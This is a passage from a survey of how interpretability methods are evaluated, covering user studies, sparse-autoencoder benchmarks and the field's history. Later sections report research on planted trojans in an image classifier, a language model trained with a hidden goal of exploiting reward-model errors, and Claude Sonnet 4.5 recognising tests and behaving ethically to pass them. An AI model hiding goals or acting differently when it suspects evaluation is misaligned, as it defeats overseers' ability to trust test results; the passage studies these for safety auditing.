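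In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They argued that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. Engineers can count how often a machine misreads postcodes, so nobody has to know how it reads them. Fairness in lending is much harder to specify, and an explanation may let a person notice a problem that no test covers.

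They complained that researchers mostly recognised interpretability on sight, and proposed three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | People predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A proxy measure | Researchers count the features a model uses |

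The first level gives the best evidence of practical value and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to use proxies mainly after experiments with people had validated them.

A common measure at the middle level is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a model will do. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output for a given input. In the usual form of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input.

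### Transparent models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear regression, which is easy to explain faithfully because its coefficients completely describe what it computes. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 lay people estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

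The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. Participants who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

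In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from noticing that an apartment is unusual. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The coefficients did harm again without the warning but made no significant difference with it. So the harm is real, but a small change to the procedure can remove it. An estate agent might have noticed the unusual combination even without a warning.

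### Predicting a neural network's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted outputs for the same new inputs again. Apart from chance and practice, any improvement should therefore come from the explanations. Testing on new inputs matters because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which reveals the model's output for the input it explains. The researchers also chose inputs so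 that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise students could have scored well by giving the true label.

The table combines the forward and counterfactual tests. It shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% before) | Income records (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly fixes the output | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
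| Prototype: a similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary: edits that flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on income records clearly helped. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test, prototypes helped with counterfactual simulation (+9.5 ± 8.6). Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are also wide enough to include useful gains from the other methods, so the study is stronger evidence that large benefits are uncommon than that the methods don't work.

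The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers still rely on them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), text from a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI system and how much they trusted it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found that people preferred written explanations to highlighted words when a system identified fake reviews. An explanation could get high ratings even if it taught people nothing about the model.

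### Looking for an unknown flaw

In the husky experiment, the students saw photographs with snow in them, including one that the model had misclassified because of the snow. An engineer checking a new model may not have such examples or know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation by training image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

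They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and didn't tell the other. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
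|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a saliency map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly concluded that participants who didn't know about the cues never conclusively rejected the flawed model, and that those who did know rejected it only with TCAV. But explanations did lower the uninformed participants' median answer for the flawed model from 4 to 3. Those who saw saliency maps or TCAV still gave the sound model a 4, but those who saw influential training examples gave both models a 3, so they had only become warier in general.

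Separate tests on medical X-rays and dog photographs help explain why people found the task hard. Saliency maps gave little sign that a model relied on the tag when the image didn't contain it, and they often highlighted the tag when it was present, even if the model didn't use it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and it missed the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it.

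### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, which makes persuasion a bigger concern. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. The answers came from DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each condition (all figures in per cent):

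| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| R1's written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept answers regardless of correctness. The paper's results don't support this well. R1's reasoning left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and it improved people's judgements as much as two-sided arguments did. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and two-sided arguments lowered it by seven, but each figure is based on only around 100 judgements, so both changes could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments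 still deserve a larger test.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

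The physicians also judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Apparent support helped when CORA was right, raising the share of mistaken physicians who adopted its answer from 34% to 77%.

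These comparisons don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Every physician saw the answer and the sources together, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it in the sources. The overall gain could also come from the answers alone. CORA was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which the paper reports its accuracy, so the physicians might have scored even higher by always giving its answer.

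### Does trust rise without accuracy?

Researchers often say that explanations make people trust a system more without making them more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest support, using three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

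The other experiments don't all show this pattern. Showing people the apartment model's coefficients didn't make them follow it more closely, and explanations made people more doubtful of the flawed dog classifier. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers became more accurate (by 29%) and more confident (by 25%) when they saw a language model's explanations, but this was a small test of the paper's own system. These results better support the weaker claim that greater trust or a higher rating isn't reliable evidence that people are making better decisions.

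Explanations helped under some conditions. LIME helped with income records, where each feature has a plain meaning, and TCAV helped people who already knew which cues to suspect. The apartment experiments suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and pointing out unusual cases. Most of this advice depends on a single experiment, so a hospital should test it with its own doctors.

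### Who reads circuits and named features

The mechanistic school mostly writes for other researchers. Barez and colleagues describe its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling a model's behaviour, none of which requires a lay person to understand the explanation. For example, the 26-head circuit that completes names in GPT-2 was not meant to help the model's users.

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to name by hand, so language models now do most of the naming. In an example from *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an AI model read the texts that activated a feature most and labeled it "references to London". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic has scored such labels. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual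 activations. This is forward simulation of a single feature, with a language model instead of a person making the predictions.

What a good score means depends on the details of the test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write labels and test each other's. They see moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, which reduces the risk of repeating researchers' mistake with BERT neurons. The test also includes texts that activate a similar feature but not this one, so a label that is too broad should score badly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead uses a language model, told to be wary of vague labels such as "things", to rate features and their labels from 1 to 5. For image features, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) asks GPT-5.6-Terra which of two pictures activates a feature more.

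Human checks of these scores tend to be small. For *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task as GPT-5-mini, predicting activations from labels for 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. This supports using the model as a cheap substitute for people on that task, but it doesn't show that the labels help anyone find a fault or predict what the whole network will do. Experiments closer to real use include the chess study with grandmasters, which came from concept-based research, and auditing games, in which teams look for a flaw that someone has hidden in a model.

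Researchers can reasonably skip user studies when they can test an explanation by intervening on the network. But they still have to read the explanation and decide what to test, and nothing suggests that a plausible but wrong label can't mislead them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating each label as a hypothesis, and testing separately what a feature means and whether the model uses it.

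### Usefulness and faithfulness

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of responses positive, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. They could help a reader check the chemistry, but they were not a record of how R1 reached its answer. R1's written reasoning may not be a faithful record either, although R1 produced it before answering.

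A faithful explanation can also fail to help, as the coefficients of the apartment model showed. An explanation that shows no benefit in a user study may still be accurate but too long, badly presented or hard to remember. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples when making predictions.

Simulation tests come closest to measuring faithfulness, because people have to predict the model's output rather than the right answer. But they only test whether an explanation conveys the model's behaviour, so they couldn't distinguish the two networks that drew the same skull.

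## Comparing methods on the same practical tasks

Engineers can also judge an interpretability method by whether it helps them do a job, such as finding a fault in a network or changing what it writes. Since 2023, researchers have compared several methods on the same jobs, along with simple alternatives that involve no interpretability, using image classifiers and language models. When the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for, simple methods usually matched or beat sparse autoencoders. But sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for.

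### Casper's list of practical results

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published a series of blog posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He asked readers how impressed they would be if mechanistic researchers announced that studying circuits had let them do the following:

- Reverse-engineer an image generator and use the results to control its pictures.
- Find and switch off neurons responsible for biases and for weaknesses to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network).
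- Find and label the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail.
- Debug a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting.
- Find hundreds of "copy/paste" attacks that people can understand.
- Rediscover faults that someone had planted in a network.

Non-mechanistic papers had already reported all six.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) studied GANs, in which an image generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. It looked for units whose activations matched the position of an object across many generated pictures, as Network Dissection had done for classifiers. Some units in a generator of church pictures matched trees. Setting these units to zero removed trees from the pictures, and activating them added trees. Other units were associated with visible defects in pictures of bedrooms, and setting those to zero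 made the pictures look better.

A copy/paste attack pastes part of one ordinary photograph into another to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. People had found a few of these attacks by hand before Casper and his collaborators automated the search with a method called SNAFUE. It generates artificial patches that fool the classifier, looks for natural images that produce similar activations in the same network, and keeps the images that fool it most reliably. An engineer can describe a natural image in words, which is often hard to do with an artificial patch because it doesn't resemble anything recognizable.

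The list is good evidence that methods from outside the mechanistic school can do practical work on full-size networks. It doesn't show that circuit analysis would do worse, because nobody had tested both kinds of method on the same tasks. The GAN study intervened on internal units, so it meets the narrow technical definition of mechanistic work and falls outside the school only in the cultural sense.

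In an interview with Filan (2023) for the podcast AXRP, Casper said that basic research is valuable too, but that it's hard to tell whether it has been useful until someone applies it. He proposed three ways to show that a tool has practical value: using it to predict how a network will respond to unusual inputs, to control what the network does, or to replace the network with a simpler system that does the same job. His own benchmark tests prediction.

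### Finding planted faults in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a full-size image classifier, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. Most of the triggers don't appear in ordinary test images, so the network could score well on a test set despite the trojans. Because the researchers planted the faults, they know what people should find, which they wouldn't know with natural faults.

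They planted the trojans by continuing the network's training on data with a few altered examples. For the patch trojans, for instance, they altered one image in every 3,000. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The last column shows how often the trigger produced the wrong label on new images:

| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rate across four trojans |
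|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is naturally in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans. They gave the methods a large advantage by using images that already contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. A good saliency map should have highlighted the patch, but most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

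Feature synthesis methods start from an output, such as "cicada", and construct an image or patch that makes the network produce it, so they don't need images that contain the trigger. If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, the result might look like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best results for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the results of all nine methods together.

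Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. No method worked in general for the style trojans. People scored highest when they saw the results of all nine methods, though the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

One of the methods was feature visualisation, which Olah and others developed in 2017, before the Circuits articles. It generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. One way of generating the images was among the best methods when applied to the output neuron for the wrong label, but another showed no convincing success. Visualising internal neurons that contributed to the wrong label worked less well than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that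 looking at several neurons separately mostly produces distractions. This is a problem for finding faults by inspecting neurons one by one, but the benchmark didn't include a full circuit analysis.

The ranking warrants caution. The methods based on adversarial patches did best, and Casper had helped invent them. He and his colleagues developed the two new ones after seeing which existing method did best on the same 12 trojans. Choosing from eight options is also easier than real debugging, because a vague yellow blob may be enough to pick out a smiley face. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find. "Rediscovering trojans" on Casper's list therefore means helping people rediscover them some of the time, under favourable conditions.

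### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect whether a text contains a concept and how well they steer a language model, which here means getting it to include the concept in its answers. The comparison used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, at two layers of each.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each layer from the labels of features in GemmaScope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. Each concept therefore had a matching feature, at least according to the feature's label, which should have helped the sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. The other methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it. The detection test also included texts that used a related word with a different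 meaning, such as "bank" in the financial sense when the concept was a river bank.

To steer with a direction w, they changed every hidden state to

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. If α is too small, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the model stops answering the question or writes nonsense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions for each concept, picked the best one, and measured the result on the other half. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

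score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. So a model that responds to every question by praising the Golden Gate Bridge does badly, even if its answers are fluent.

These are the averages over both models and all layers:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
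| Best of three fine-tuning methods | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a few added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
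| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

In the fourth row from the bottom, a probe was one of the best ways to detect a concept and one of the worst ways to steer. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept raises the activation of neuron A, and neurons A and B also rise and fall together for unrelated reasons. A probe can detect the concept well by computing A − B, which cancels the unrelated changes. But adding this direction to a hidden state also lowers B, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between average activations with and without the concept is a less accurate classifier, but adding it changes only A, as the concept does.

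The sparse autoencoders' poor detection score was mostly due to choosing the wrong features. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, without training anything else, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They blame the automatically written labels, which often described particular words instead of more abstract ideas. But the better choice of feature didn't improve steering, so bad labels can't fully explain the poor steering results.

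The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using the language model's activations, scored 0.914. Many of the texts must have been identifiable by their vocabulary alone, so a high score doesn't show that a method found anything more abstract than word choice.

Prompting steered the models better than the other methods did, and its lead was larger on the larger model. This matters for controlling a model, because writing a prompt is much easier than finding the right direction inside a network. It doesn't mean that prompting gives a better understanding of the network, since a user can get Gemma to mention the Golden Gate Bridge without learning anything about how it represents bridges. This kind of comparison ranks methods on the chosen task, so researchers can still learn something true about a model from a method that ranks low. A direction can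 also steer well for reasons that have little to do with its label.

The choice of baselines matters as much as the choice of task. A speaker in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, complained that steering researchers are often reluctant to run the strongest baselines for controlling a model. AxBench includes these baselines, but, as with the trojan benchmark, its designers also invented one of the highest-ranked methods. That method, ReFT-r1, was the only one using a single direction that came close to matching fine-tuning.

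#### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. They also found evidence that steering doesn't depend on having very few features active at a time, although this sparsity is the method's defining property.

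This is a large improvement on the original result, and suggests that the features were better than Wu and colleagues' test indicated. But LoRA had scored well below prompting in AxBench, so matching it wouldn't make sparse autoencoders the best way to steer. Sparse autoencoders also lose some of their main advantage under the supervised procedure, because it needs labelled examples, and someone who has those can compute a difference between averages in seconds.

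### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

Sparse autoencoders might still improve probes. A probe trained on all the numbers in a hidden state can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few features with clear meanings might rely on the right evidence and so keep working on unfamiliar inputs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this prediction and found that it was mostly wrong. In its work on recognising harmful requests, published in 2025, ordinary linear probes did better than probes restricted to a few sparse features, including on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team also got poor results when it used sparse autoencoders to remove particular knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning.

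Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification datasets. They focused on conditions where sparse autoencoders seemed most likely to help, such as few training examples, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Sparse-autoencoder probes beat standard methods on some datasets, but a researcher can't know in advance which ones. So they also tested adding these probes to a set of standard methods and letting the researcher pick among them, and found that this didn't consistently improve the results.

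This is a good comparison because it measures what a new method adds for someone who already has the old ones. The researchers could also get similar results with simpler methods when finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns in datasets, two tasks for which sparse autoencoders had looked useful.

Google DeepMind says its team could have learned this far earlier. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and mainly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Lower error is better, but the team could not use an improvement in error to predict what an autoencoder would be good for.

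### Finding something unexpected

Every method in these tests starts from a list of concepts, so the tests don't measure the discovery of unknown concepts, which is the main strength of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

Its examples include features that distinguish people and things the model can recall facts about from those it can't. A researcher could easily train a probe for this distinction, but would first have to suspect that the model represents it. Another example is planning in a model from Anthropic. When the model wrote rhymes, features for a possible rhyming word were active before it began the line that the word would end.

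Discovery is harder to measure than classification because nobody knows how many unexpected features a method should have found. Researchers get around this by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it.

#### The auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the same model. Three found it, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

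This is a much more realistic test than detecting the Golden Gate Bridge, because the teams had to work out what was wrong as well as find evidence for it. But it doesn't isolate the contribution of sparse autoencoders. The unsuccessful team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, and the lack of either could explain its failure.

The training data also made the game easier than a real audit would be. Marks and colleagues taught the model its goal by training it on artificial documents that described the errors of reward models. These documents were conspicuous, and an auditor who found them would have a strong clue without looking inside the network. Internal features related to the documents would give the same clue. If a model developed a bad goal gradually through rewards in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find. A fairer test of sparse autoencoders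 would give two groups of auditors the same model and data, but give the autoencoder to only one group.

#### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language instead of listing features. Barez and colleagues discuss Patchscopes, which uses a language model to explain its own intermediate representations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to put activations into words. MIT AI Alignment's course outline *Week 6* presents a more recent tool, natural language autoencoders, as a way to reveal thoughts that a model doesn't express, including its awareness that someone is testing it.

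A sentence such as "the model suspects a test" is easier to use than a feature number, but easier to believe without checking. The language model that writes the sentence could guess something plausible from the prompt's topic alone. So a useful comparison would include a baseline given only the prompt and the studied model's answer, to show whether using the activations uncovers hidden behaviour more often.

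### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it through its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model being much better at recognising tests and deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. The score therefore gave little information about how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

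Anthropic's interpretability researchers, led by Jack Lindsey, computed a steering vector for awareness of being tested. Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Google DeepMind reported that the best vector came from a single contrastive pair of prompts and that sparse autoencoders did no better.

#### Why one pair could be enough

Suppose two prompts describe the same situation, except that one indicates a test and the other a real conversation. Their activations at some layer can be written as

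h(test) = s + t + e₁

h(real) = s + e₂

where s is everything the two prompts have in common, t is the effect of recognising a test, and e₁ and e₂ come from accidental differences in wording. Subtracting one from the other gives

u = h(test) − h(real) = t + (e₁ − e₂)

The shared part s cancels, however complicated it is, so the researchers don't need to know how the model represents the rest of the situation. To steer the model, they replace h with h − αu.

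With many pairs, the accidental differences would tend to average out. One pair is enough if t is much larger than those differences, which is plausible here because the model recognised tests so readily and the distinction strongly affected its behaviour. The model must also represent tests in roughly the same direction across situations, or a vector from one pair wouldn't work in the others.

A vector that captured only part of the model's representation of tests was also enough for this task. It only had to weaken that representation enough to change some of the model's decisions, and the researchers could measure whether it did. They could get a useful result without understanding how Sonnet 4.5 detects a test or uses that information.

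A method's rank on one task can be a poor guide to its value on another. Prompting beat every kind of steering in AxBench, but it may not help keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested, since a prompt assuring the model that it isn't could easily make it more suspicious. Developers could instead make the tests more realistic, but Google DeepMind expects this to get very difficult in the long term.

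#### What the 8% leaves uncertain

The main doubt is whether the extra misbehaviour came from reduced awareness of testing or from a side effect of the vector. A prompt that indicates a test may also make a model think about being judged, about ethics or about fictional scenarios. If so, u also contains some of that, and subtracting u could make the model less careful about ethics even if it still believed it was in a test. A large enough change to the activations might also damage the model's general judgement.

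The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%. Side effects of the steering would make the figure too high. Any remaining awareness would make it too low, and Google DeepMind describes the steering as only a partial fix. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests put it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Random vectors of the same length, like the random directions in amnesic probing, control for general damage, but they can't rule out that u contains something specific about ethics. To test for that, researchers could subtract u in situations the model already takes to be real. The model would have little awareness of testing to remove, so any rise in misbehaviour would come from some other effect of u.

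## How two research communities formed and met

Subtracting one activation from another to get a direction, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is an old technique in language research. Mikolov and colleagues made it famous in 2013 with word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this arithmetic in later work on steering vectors. Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for language models at a computational linguistics conference in 2022. Turner and colleagues, who came from AI alignment, followed in 2023 with a version that needs no training.

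Several interpretability methods have a double history like this. Two groups of researchers studied language models for years while publishing in different places, and they disagree about how much of the newer group's work was original.

### Language researchers organise, 2016–2020

By December 2018, there was enough work on the internal workings of neural language networks for Belinkov and Glass (2018) to survey it in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. They called the subject a "hot topic" and described probing as standard practice with little theory behind it. They also noted that few people had tried to explain a network's individual predictions, which was the main use of saliency maps in computer vision.

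The first BlackboxNLP workshop had taken place a month earlier at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. It drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to its organisers' report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). Some participants systematically changed a network's input or tried to decode information from its hidden states. Others redesigned networks to make them easier to explain, or tested them on simplified artificial languages.

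In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) explain that understanding how the best models behave had become critical because researchers kept pushing for better performance. According to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics*, the track received 95 submissions and accepted 29, while the long-established track for machine learning methods received 296. Interpretability was still a modest part of language research when Olah and his colleagues published *Zoom In* that March, but it already had a survey, a popular workshop and a conference track.

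### A name that suited vision better than language

The Circuits articles appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, and were about an image classifier. Olah has since said that a senior colleague at Google Brain, put off by saliency maps, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade people like this colleague to reconsider the field. In vision, there was a real contrast between circuits and saliency maps.

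Saphra counted citations at ICML 2020 and found a ratio of more than three to one in favour of vision, which helps explain why saliency could be mistaken for the whole field. But the count covers only one year and includes papers on every subject, so it can't show what Olah and his colleagues had read.

In 2021 the group turned to language models and kept the name. Language researchers had sometimes borrowed saliency maps, but they mostly used probes, examined attention maps and studied neurons. By then some were also copying activations between runs. The contrast that justified "mechanistic" in vision hardly existed in language, and the word seemed to separate the newcomers from researchers already doing similar work.

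The newcomers did bring new results. Earlier studies had described single attention heads that behaved predictably, while their work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of the split, say this finding excited language researchers too.

### Growth on forums and chat servers

Anthropic published its Transformer Circuits articles on its own website. Until mid-2023, most other mechanistic research appeared on blogs and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers discussed it on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many had come from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival. The training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has been one of their main routes into the field since 2021. Charities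 connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given the field millions of dollars in grants.

Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing this work, since a better understanding of models might speed up dangerous capabilities. Others wanted more contact with universities. Many language researchers, meanwhile, didn't know the alignment community existed. Mechanistic researchers never saw them on the forums and may have concluded that they weren't interested. Popular guides for newcomers started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, which left out most of the early probing and neuron studies. In 2023, Casper wrote that he had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

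The mechanistic school began to publish at academic conferences around 2023. That year's ICLR included the paper on the name-completion circuit and a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a small network learns modular addition. Nanda wrote that he had put a lot of effort into adapting the addition study to academic interests and language, and that he hoped it would interest more academics. Language researchers were now more likely to see the school's work, and some found parts of it familiar.

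### The charge of reinvention

In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov complained that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Casper, a member of the AI safety community, made the longest version of this criticism in a blog series. The criticism is easier to assess for particular pairs of methods than for the field as a whole.

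#### Activation patching and causal mediation

Researchers used activation patching before the mechanistic school took it up. Nanda's guide later credited the method to the wrong paper, but that error was not a claim to have invented it, and the ROME and name-completion papers both cite the earlier work. The name-completion team also made substantial additions with path patching and its tests of a whole circuit.

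Causal scrubbing is a closer case. Redwood Research introduced it in 2022 to test hypotheses about how a network works. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the replacement should make no difference, then check whether the network still performs as well. The method is very similar to Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions, though in those the replacement should change the output in a way the hypothesis predicts.

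A reader commented under Casper's post that causal scrubbing resembled Geiger's earlier work. One of its creators replied that they had known Geiger's work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. The two methods test for different results, so causal scrubbing was not a simple duplicate. But readers of the original causal scrubbing post would not have learned of the earlier method from it.

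#### Superposition and disentanglement

Casper's most detailed example is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. He points out that in 2012 Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations, in which several properties of the input share the same neurons, and that a large literature on disentangling them followed. *Zoom In* mentioned this literature once, without a citation, and called the neurons polysemantic. Arora and colleagues had already used the term "superposition" in 2016 for the way one list of numbers can combine a word's different meanings, such as the two meanings of "tie".

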